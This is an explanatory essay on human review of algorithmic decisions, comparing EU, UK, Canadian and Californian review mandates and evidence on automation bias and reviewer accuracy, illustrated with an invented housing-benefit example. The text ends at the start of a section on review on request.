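# Human review of algorithmic decisions: how often to review, how many reviewers to use, and what to do when they disagree

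## What do human-review laws require, and what do they leave open?

Human review of an algorithmic decision means that a person who can change the decision examines it, or examines the algorithm's proposal before anyone acts on it. Legislators have required such review for almost fifty years. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 forbade courts to base a decision involving an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing, and a European directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). A review mandate is a law, regulation or binding policy that requires human review. Mandates now cover refused benefits, declined loans, closed driver accounts and denied medical treatment. Few of them specify how often a person must review decisions, how many reviewers are needed, or whose view prevails when reviewers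 disagree.

In an invented example, a woman applies to a public agency for housing support. The agency's algorithm finds two deposits in her bank records, counts them as undeclared earnings and refuses the claim. The deposits were loan repayments from a relative, so the refusal is wrong. The algorithm refuses 100,000 claims a year, 4,000 of them wrongly. A reviewer takes 20 minutes per case, notices 70% of the wrong refusals and wrongly objects to 3% of the correct ones.

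Prior review happens before a decision takes effect, which here means before the agency sends the refusal. Later review happens afterwards, at the woman's request or on the agency's own initiative. In either case, the reviewer can let a wrong decision stand (a missed error) or object to a correct one (a false objection). If the agency's reviewers read all 100,000 refusals, they would catch 2,800 of the wrong ones, miss the other 1,200, and object to 2,880 of the 96,000 correct ones. Slightly more than half of their objections would be mistaken, even though they judge 97% of the correct refusals correctly, because correct refusals far outnumber wrong ones.

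### Review that decides and review that corrects

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes reviewers who help make a decision from those who correct one that would otherwise stand. First-degree overseers have counterfactual influence, meaning that their actions could have changed the initial output. Examples are doctors who weigh a diagnosis from software and judges who consult a risk score before sentencing. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only reverse an existing output. The same system can have both. Meta's content moderators are first-degree overseers when they decide whether a post stays up, and the company's Oversight Board hears appeals against the results. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

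Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, redefine the difference in terms of causation. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. On an older, influential scale of automation levels, the computer acts if a human approves at level 5 and gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. The housing claim supports their view. Suppose the responsible officer is ill for a week. If a refusal needs the officer's signature, the woman's claim waits. If refusals go out every Friday unless the officer stops them, she receives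 hers on Friday without anyone having read the file.

In deciding review, a decision cannot take effect until a person approves it, while in correcting review, a person can change or stop a decision that would otherwise stand. Both can happen before a decision takes effect. Suppose an algorithm refuses a woman's claim. If the refusal needs an official's signature, the official is doing deciding review. If it takes effect unless the official vetoes it by Friday, the official is doing correcting review. Review after a decision has taken effect is always correcting review, but it may correct something other than that decision. For example, auditors who read last month's logs and adjust the algorithm's settings help future claimants but don't change the woman's refusal.

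Neither position guarantees that the reviewer pays attention. An officer who signs 60 refusals an hour, when each file needs 20 minutes, checks almost nothing, even though no refusal can go out without that signature. Baum and Laux therefore deny that a person who must click "approve" but exercises no judgement is an overseer, and they think that a well-prepared person at the switch can protect people better. Experiments can measure how often reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The legal texts mostly rely on adjectives such as "meaningful" and "effective" to address this risk.

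### The GDPR: a person in every decision, or a person on request

The best-known mandate is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the individual explicitly consents. Rijo explains that in the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must set its own suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on such a law, so the woman's access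 to a reviewer would depend on a national statute.

Organisations can comply in two ways. They can involve a person in the decision, in which case Article 22 no longer applies, or they can fully automate it under one of the exceptions and, at least where the exception is contract or consent, review it for people who ask. An agency that adds human review before a decision also takes that decision outside the rules on intervention and contest, so a claimant whose file a reviewer hastily signed may have fewer rights under Article 22 than one whose decision was fully automated. Other law, such as a statutory right of appeal, may still let that claimant challenge the decision.

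The Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted guidelines on Article 22 in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The EDPB endorsed them that May. According to the passages that Laux quotes, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the "authority and competence to change the decision". The Working Party also read the article as a prohibition, which protects even claimants who never complain. If it were a right that individuals had to invoke, an agency could automate freely until somebody objected.

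Article 22 and those passages of the guidelines do not specify how often a person must review decisions, but the answer follows from the fact that the rule applies to each decision separately. If the agency sends one refusal in ten to an officer, the other nine are still made without a person's help and are prohibited unless an exception covers them. The rule provides no similar basis for inferring how many reviewers are needed. The requirement that the reviewer have authority to change the decision is relevant to disagreement, but only between a person and the algorithm. It lets the person depart from the algorithm without setting a standard for when to do so.

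Critics have long objected to the word "solely" in Article 22. Laux gives the example of software that recommends which students a university should admit. If an employee makes the final decision, the software falls outside the article, however closely the employee follows its recommendations. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. An organisation can no longer assume that having a person make the final decision exempts all the earlier automated steps from Article 22. The ruling does not specify how much weight that person must give to other evidence.

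The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, summarises a fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber. According to the summary, the company's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer reviews, and closed them permanently when low reviews persisted. This breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions because no person was involved, regardless of how many of the suspended drivers had committed fraud. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

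The 2016 text of Article 22 still applies, but it may change, though probably less than the European Commission once wanted. The Commission proposed amending it as part of a package on data law and, in Rijo's account, tried to move away from reading the article as a prohibition. The member states resisted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April 2026, presents a compromise text that keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. The accompanying recital would make the contract exception easier to use, because an organisation would not have to show that only a fully automated decision would work. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in the autumn, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance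 but raise privacy concerns*.

### The AI Act: oversight of a system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override that output or stop the system.

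These duties concern what overseers must be able to do. The provider of the system must make intervention possible, and the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". No clause sets the share of outputs that a person must review. The overseer must be free to disregard the system "in any particular situation", which implies that they can access individual cases, but not that they must read them all. An officer who monitors refusal rates on a dashboard and checks files that look odd could meet the article's requirements, if the system's risks are low enough for such light oversight. Baum and Laux go further and make this part of their definition of an overseer, who can intervene without taking part in each decision.

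Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring correcting review, whereas the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR points to deciding review. Their reading of the word "overseen" is plausible, but Article 14 also covers systems that supply "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". With those systems, the person who decides may be the only one available to oversee. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but warn that combining them compromises critical distance. They suggest having a second, independent person watch the aggregate pattern of decisions while the officer handles the files, though Article 14 does not require this.

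When Laux wrote in 2023, it was unclear whether Article 14 covered review after a decision had been made. The European Parliament had proposed that high-risk systems be designed to allow "thorough investigation after an incident", but the current article does not include those words. The woman in the example could not use Article 14 to have her refusal reconsidered. Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but an explanation would not overturn the refusal.

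The article refers to "natural persons" but sets no minimum number, apart from a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. It contains nothing on disagreement between overseers.

None of these duties applies yet. Parliament and Council agreed a new timetable in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This amendment, which is separate from the pending package on data law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For another year, the GDPR and national law will be the main legal constraints on an EU agency that automates refusals.

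### The United Kingdom: "every time"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now fully automate a significant decision if it puts safeguards in place. Stricter conditions remain for special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. These would affect many benefits agencies, because claims for disability support almost always involve health data. Without the claimant's explicit consent, an agency would need legal authority and a recognised ground of substantial public interest to fully automate the decision.

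Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, set out its view on 31 March 2026 in a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under the draft, the reviewer should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system well enough to question it, and take account of the relevant data. People should apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", and ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient", because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

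The regulator wrote "should", which in its guidance usually marks what it expects of organisations, while "must" marks a legal duty. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a law firm's note on the draft, instead says the assessment "must happen every time". The stronger word may prove right in practice, because if a decision that no person looked at is solely automated by definition, the result follows from the statute regardless of the guidance's wording. The regulator did write "must" about timing, requiring the involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

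"Every time" is a condition for treating a decision as more than solely automated, not a general duty of full review, meaning review of every decision of a given kind. To fall outside Articles 22A to 22D, an agency must have someone examine each of the 100,000 refusals, which would take about 33,300 working hours a year. If it accepts being covered by those articles, it need not examine any of them in advance. The draft's examples include a system that works out whether someone is entitled to a social security benefit and how much to pay. This counts as automated decision-making, so the safeguards apply.

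Article 22C sets out those safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's companion chapter, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement, which is part of making the decision, from human intervention, which is a review that someone requests after a solely automated decision. The organisation must respond to a request within one month, with up to two more months for complex cases or repeated requests. Random checks do not meet the requirement for human intervention either, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

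How much protection this gives depends on how many people request intervention. If one in ten of the 4,000 wrongly refused claimants did, reviewers would see 400 wrong refusals and correct 280 of them, leaving 3,720 in place. Reviewing every file before a decision would leave 1,200. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, but the article sets no minimum request rate below which the agency would have to look for errors itself. The draft does tell organisations to analyse the results of requested reviews and to treat frequent reversals as a possible sign of a problem with the system.

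The draft sets no minimum number of reviewers, and its examples suggest that one is enough. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. The regulator accepts this as meaningful involvement. No example has two reviewers, or a reviewer and a superior who disagree.

All of this comes from draft guidance, which was open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the older guidance available until the new version is final. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice, which was still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The articles themselves already bind organisations, but a draft ICO impact assessment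 from May 2026 refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

### Canada and California: a person for the serious cases

The Canadian Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since April 2019 and amended several times, requires federal departments to assess each system with a questionnaire and assign it an impact level from I to IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person. Levels III and IV are for systems whose decisions can have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, and at these levels a person must make the final decision.

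This is deciding review, and at the two upper levels it covers every decision. The requirement depends on the system's level rather than on how doubtful a case is, so a human must decide even the easiest refusals once a system reaches level III, while a level II system may issue a doubtful refusal without a human decision. Whether the housing algorithm would reach level III depends on the department's answers about duration, reversibility and the people affected. The rule requires one human decision-maker but not a second, and it contains no procedure for officials who disagree about a file.

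California has two human-review mandates that differ widely. One is the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to health insurers and health plans. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The Act specifies the reviewer's profession, whereas the European texts require only "competence" or "training". Its ban covers only decisions against the patient, so an insurer may let software approve requests, and reviewers won't see the wrong approvals. The same happens in the housing example when reviewers check only refusals.

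Review by one clinician satisfies the Act. If a second clinician at the insurer thinks the treatment is necessary, this rule does not determine which opinion counts. Patients can challenge a denial through separate procedures.

The state's privacy regulations are broader but less strict. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. The rules bind businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits agency. They apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. Technology falls outside that definition if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output together with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must generally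 let people opt out of the automated process, though in many cases it may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Like the European rules, California's provide for human involvement either in the decision or on request, but they do not generally prohibit automated decisions.

### The three questions compared

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "No rule" means that the provision itself contains none, though sector-specific or procedural law may supply one.

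| Text | Must a person review every decision? | How many reviewers? | What if they disagree? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the European guidelines | Yes, to escape the restriction; under the contract and consent exceptions, only on request | No rule | Reviewer needs authority to change the decision; no rule for two reviewers | Applies since May 2018; amendments under discussion |
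| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No rule; oversight in proportion to risk | No general rule | Overseer must be able to override the system; no rule for two overseers | Duties start 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Only on request, if the decision is solely automated | No rule | No rule | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| ICO draft guidance | Yes, for a decision to count as more than solely automated | No rule; one person in its example | Reviewer needs authority to alter the decision; no rule for two reviewers | Draft of March 2026; consultation closed in May 2026 |
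| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Yes | No rule; one decision-maker suffices | A person decides; no rule for two officials | In effect since April 2019 |
| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | Yes, for adverse decisions on medical necessity | One clinician suffices | No rule | In effect since January 2025 |
| California, privacy regulations | No; the business may offer an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal | One reviewer suffices | Reviewer needs authority to overturn the decision; no rule for two reviewers | Duties start 1 January 2027 |

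Authority to change a decision only partly settles what happens when a reviewer and the algorithm disagree. Reviewers who read all the refusals in the example would contradict the algorithm 5,680 times a year, and the algorithm would be right in 2,880 of those cases. If the reviewers had full authority and no standard of proof to meet, they would pay all 5,680 claims. An agency might prefer to require a written reason or new evidence before an objection takes effect. The mandates permit this as long as the reviewer keeps real discretion, but they do not specify when requiring reasons begins to undermine that discretion.

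The texts give even less guidance when two human reviewers disagree. Suppose the woman lives in the United Kingdom and asks for human intervention. An officer accepts her explanation of the deposits and wants to pay, but a supervisor, who has to countersign, finds the bank records unconvincing and wants to refuse. Both are trained, have read the file and have authority. She has obtained human intervention whichever of them prevails, and whether she receives the money depends on the agency's own countersigning rule.

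## Must a person review every decision?

The simplest way to satisfy a review mandate is to have a person look at every decision. Under full review, an officer opens the file of the woman whose loan repayments the algorithm mistook for earnings, even if she doesn't know how to complain. Officers also have a chance to catch every wrong refusal. If they read only some of the files, a claimant whose file they don't read can get a correction only by asking for one, and many people don't ask.

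Some laws give a further reason to review every decision, because they treat a decision as automated unless a person took a real part in it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, on recruitment software, describes a manager who sees every candidate marked red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. It writes that human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". When it dealt with employers, it often saw signs that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers at all.

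### What full review costs and corrects

The 33,300 hours of full review in the housing example would occupy 21 full-time officers, if each works 1,600 hours a year. That is an average of almost 12 hours for each of the 2,800 corrections. If every objection leads to payment, the agency ends the year with 4,080 wrong outcomes, slightly more than the 4,000 it would have had without review. Those 4,080 consist of 1,200 people wrongly refused and 2,880 wrongly paid, whereas all 4,000 errors without review are wrongful refusals. Full review is therefore an improvement only if refusing someone who is entitled is worse than paying someone who isn't, as is usually the case with housing support.

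An agency that cannot hire 21 officers may cut the time per case instead. The table is based on the assumption that officers miss more wrong refusals as they speed up. The percentages below the first row are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Minutes per case | Wrong refusals noticed | Hours a year | Corrected | Missed | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 33,300 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 11.9 |
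| 10 | 50% | 16,700 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 6,700 | 1,200 | 2,800 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,700 | 200 | 3,800 | 8.3 |

If the rate of false objections stays at 3%, every row also includes 2,880 false objections, which make up about seven in ten of all objections at four minutes a case. Hurried officers would probably object less often overall, so the true number might be lower. The last column could mislead a manager because four-minute review looks twice as efficient as 20-minute review, but it leaves another 1,600 people with a wrong refusal. An organisation chart would not show this difference, because all four rows count as full review.

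### Automation bias

Officers may not notice every error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI system, and the workers had to say whether it was right. The researchers had planted errors among the figures. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules in the instructions.

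The woman's refusal contains an error of this last kind. The deposits are in her bank records and the amounts are right, but the algorithm applied the wrong rule to them. If all 4,000 wrong refusals were like hers and officers caught 31%, full review would correct only 1,240, because opening more files doesn't help officers recognise the error. Trained officers might catch a different share, since Beck and colleagues tested online workers on unfamiliar material. Their scored tables also contained four errors in seven, whereas 96 out of 100 refusals in the queue here are correct.

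Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct ones, so their accuracy was only slightly higher than that of the other workers (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect. Many offices impose a similar burden by letting an officer confirm a refusal with a click but requiring a written justification to overturn it. Such a rule may discourage mistaken objections, but it will probably also discourage some justified ones.

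Professionals also give way to wrong advice, though how often depends heavily on the setting. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for incorrect advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and good advice corrected their mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, the 7% understates how often experts give way to wrong advice when they receive it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0% in its two samples.

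*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a rating suggested by AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

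The gap may exist because the pathology experts committed to an estimate before they saw the machine's, while the radiologists did not have to state their own view first. An officer who opens a file headed "refused: undeclared earnings" is in the same position as the radiologists. The tasks and measures differ too much for this comparison to settle the matter, but an agency could easily try having officers record their own decision before they see the algorithm's.

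*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. This is somewhat reassuring for a benefits agency with experienced staff, although the mammography result shows that expertise alone does not always prevent the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, so no single percentage from these experiments can be applied to a new office.

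### Errors that seldom occur

An officer who reviews the housing refusals reads 24 correct ones for every wrong one. Psychologists have studied a similar task, visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic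 and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect, because the radiologists knew that the second session was a test. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The broader literature supports them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised effect of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. In most of the rare-target conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, a range that includes the 4% in the housing example.

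If officers behave in the same way, the 70% and the 3% in the example would both tend to fall as wrong refusals become rarer. If the agency improved its algorithm until only 1% of refusals were wrong, the officers would have fewer errors to find and would probably miss a larger share of them, but the review would still take 33,300 hours.

Caruso and colleagues also give reasons for caution about the size of the effect. It was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right, which few workplaces do. Small studies also tended to report the most extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias. The direction of the effect is well established for images such as X-rays, but only plausible for claim files. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity has different effects when searchers must handle objects to find the target,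 and leafing through bank statements may be closer to that kind of search.

Mind wandering may partly explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

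### The default-judgment experiment

The closest test on legal files comes from Los Angeles. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a contest. The county court's staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each file, which has about 55 pages, and check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed an amendment first. In a subsample of 92 requests, all of which had been through the court's review, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court had rejected none of those six on the grounds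 the audit identified.

The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. If a student had not reached a requirement, the website marked it as satisfied. One group worked from the files alone. The group it was compared with also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement and links to the passages behind each recommendation. Each group produced 204 case reviews.

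Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They rejected 82% of the cases with the most serious defects, compared with 73% for students without it, but each group had only 11 such reviews, so the difference is one review. Students with the assistant wrongly found a serious defect in 9% of the sound files, compared with 18% for those without it, and this comparison is based on many more cases.

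These students were checking creditors' filings, not an algorithm's decisions, but the second group also had to check an AI assistant's recommendations. That group caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some in cases that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, the group was slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. This is evidence that people who review AI output don't merely copy it.

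The students' better detection may be due to their having 10 minutes instead of the court's four, or to their checklist, fresh training and knowledge that they were in a study. The aided students also wrongly objected to 9% of correct decisions, against the 3% assumed for the housing agency's officers. At 9%, the officers would make 8,640 false objections a year to the 96,000 correct refusals, instead of 2,880. Experienced officers should do better than novices, but 3% may still be too low.

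### Approval in 1.2 seconds

In practice, even when a rule requires a person to sign every refusal, there may be almost no review. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a process called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compared the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code and flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that the doctors did not open the patient files. At that speed, one officer could sign all 100,000 housing refusals in about 33 hours, a thousandth of the time needed to review each one for 20 minutes.

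Cigna (2023) responded in July that media reports had misrepresented the process. In a fuller reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, for about 50 low-cost procedures. It says the process pays 94% of the claims automatically and runs after treatment, so it denies payment, not care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, and it told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they could reject claims without examining them. In the fuller reply, Cigna doesn't give an alternative figure for the time per case.

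Courts have not settled the dispute. Patients brought a class action in California, and the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August shows that they were still gathering evidence, with a trial set for November 2027. Whether or not the process was lawful, ordinary code matching may not need 20 minutes of a doctor's time, but it does need a way to catch claims that fit no code. ProPublica describes a patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

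### Can better conditions restore attention?

Defenders of full review can answer that the fault in cases like these lies with bad working conditions, not with review itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) makes this case in detail, recommending that organisations give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions, training, the information behind each output and the freedom to override it without fear. It gives examples where these conditions were missing. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, inadequate training and managers who discouraged overrides left them with little real control. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed overpayments of welfare, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets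 that rewarded volume.

Those examples of bad conditions ruining review don't show that good conditions repair it, and the experimental support for each remedy is uneven.

Spending more time on a review has mixed results. After adjusting for other differences between workers, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Without that adjustment, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. In visual search, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also led to more false alarms. Four minutes is still too short for a 55-page file, because an officer needs time to open the bank records to find the loan, even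 though ample time doesn't guarantee that the officer will notice it.

There is also little evidence that training or motivating reviewers helps. The EU's AI Act asks providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness does not address the system design and setting that contribute to the bias. Financial incentives had little effect in the emissions experiment. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports better results from interest in the task and from misleading people about their performance. An agency could encourage interest, but it could hardly lie to its officers every day. Planting known errors in the queue is a similar but more honest method, though it is mainly useful for measuring whether review works.

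The best evidence concerns how cases are presented to reviewers. In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a specific fact, such as the date of the last payment. It gave them a passage to check, which was quicker than searching. But a fluent explanation can make decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. For the woman's claim, this suggests showing the two deposits, the bank's description of them and the rule on loans side by side, without a paragraph on why the system flagged undeclared earnings. However, Worledge and colleagues measured only one four-hour session, and they warn that reviewers may come to rely on the assistant more, or less, over months of use.

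### When full review is worth its cost

The choice can be put as a comparison for a single refusal. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong, *d* the share of wrong refusals that officers notice, *f* the share of correct ones to which they object, and *t* the hours per case. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong refusal that no later appeal would undo, *P* the cost of a wrong payment and *W* the cost of an hour of review. Review is worth its cost if

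*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *P* + *t* × *W*.

In the example, *H* must exceed 1.03*P* + 11.9*W*, which means a wrong refusal must do more harm than a wrong payment and about 12 hours of an officer's time combined. If officers notice only 31% of the errors, the threshold rises to 2.3*P* + 27*W*. If they notice 70% but one in five of the algorithm's refusals is wrong, it drops to 0.17*P* + 2.4*W*.

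Full review makes most sense where errors are common, or where each one is serious and hard to reverse. A new algorithm with an unknown error rate may warrant full review for its first months, even if a mature one does not. The case for full review is also stronger where few people appeal, because hardly anyone else will find the errors. A housing refusal that can end in eviction could easily justify 12 hours of work, but a refused travel refund of $30 could not, unless the algorithm was so poor that the agency should withdraw it.

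The formula leaves out the value of individual attention for its own sake. A claimant may reasonably want a person to consider her situation even if the refusal is correct, and for decisions about custody or deportation that may be reason enough to review every case. But this argument supports full review only if reviewers have time to consider each case properly. If a file takes 20 minutes to review and reviewers have only four minutes for each, the agency would do better to review fewer files thoroughly where the law allows. Where the law requires a person to be involved in every decision, the agency has to add reviewer hours or make fewer decisions.

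## If only some decisions are reviewed, which ones and how many?

Suppose the housing agency can pay for two officers instead of 21. At 20 minutes a file, they can read about 10,000 of the 100,000 refusals each year. If the law allows the algorithm to handle the other 90,000 alone, the agency has to decide which 10,000 the officers read.

The agency can wait for people to ask for a review, review every decision with a given outcome, pick the cases that seem most likely to be wrong, or choose cases at random. The table applies each method to the example, again assuming that officers notice 70% of wrong refusals and object to 3% of correct ones, and that one in ten wrongly refused claimants asks for a review. Two more assumptions are invented: one in a hundred correctly refused claimants also asks, and the agency has a model that can flag a tenth of the refusals, including half of all the wrong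 ones.

| Refusals that officers read | Files | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected | False objections | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose claimants ask | 1,360 | 400 | 280 | 29 | 1.6 |
| All refusals, but no approvals | 100,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,880 | 11.9 |
| The 10% with the highest predicted risk | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 240 | 2.4 |
| A random 10% | 10,000 | 400 | 280 | 288 | 11.9 |

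Targeted review corrects five times as many errors as a random sample of the same size. Review on request corrects as many errors as the random sample in about a seventh of the time. The random sample is less efficient than either, but with each of the other methods there is a particular kind of error that reviewers never see.

### Review on request

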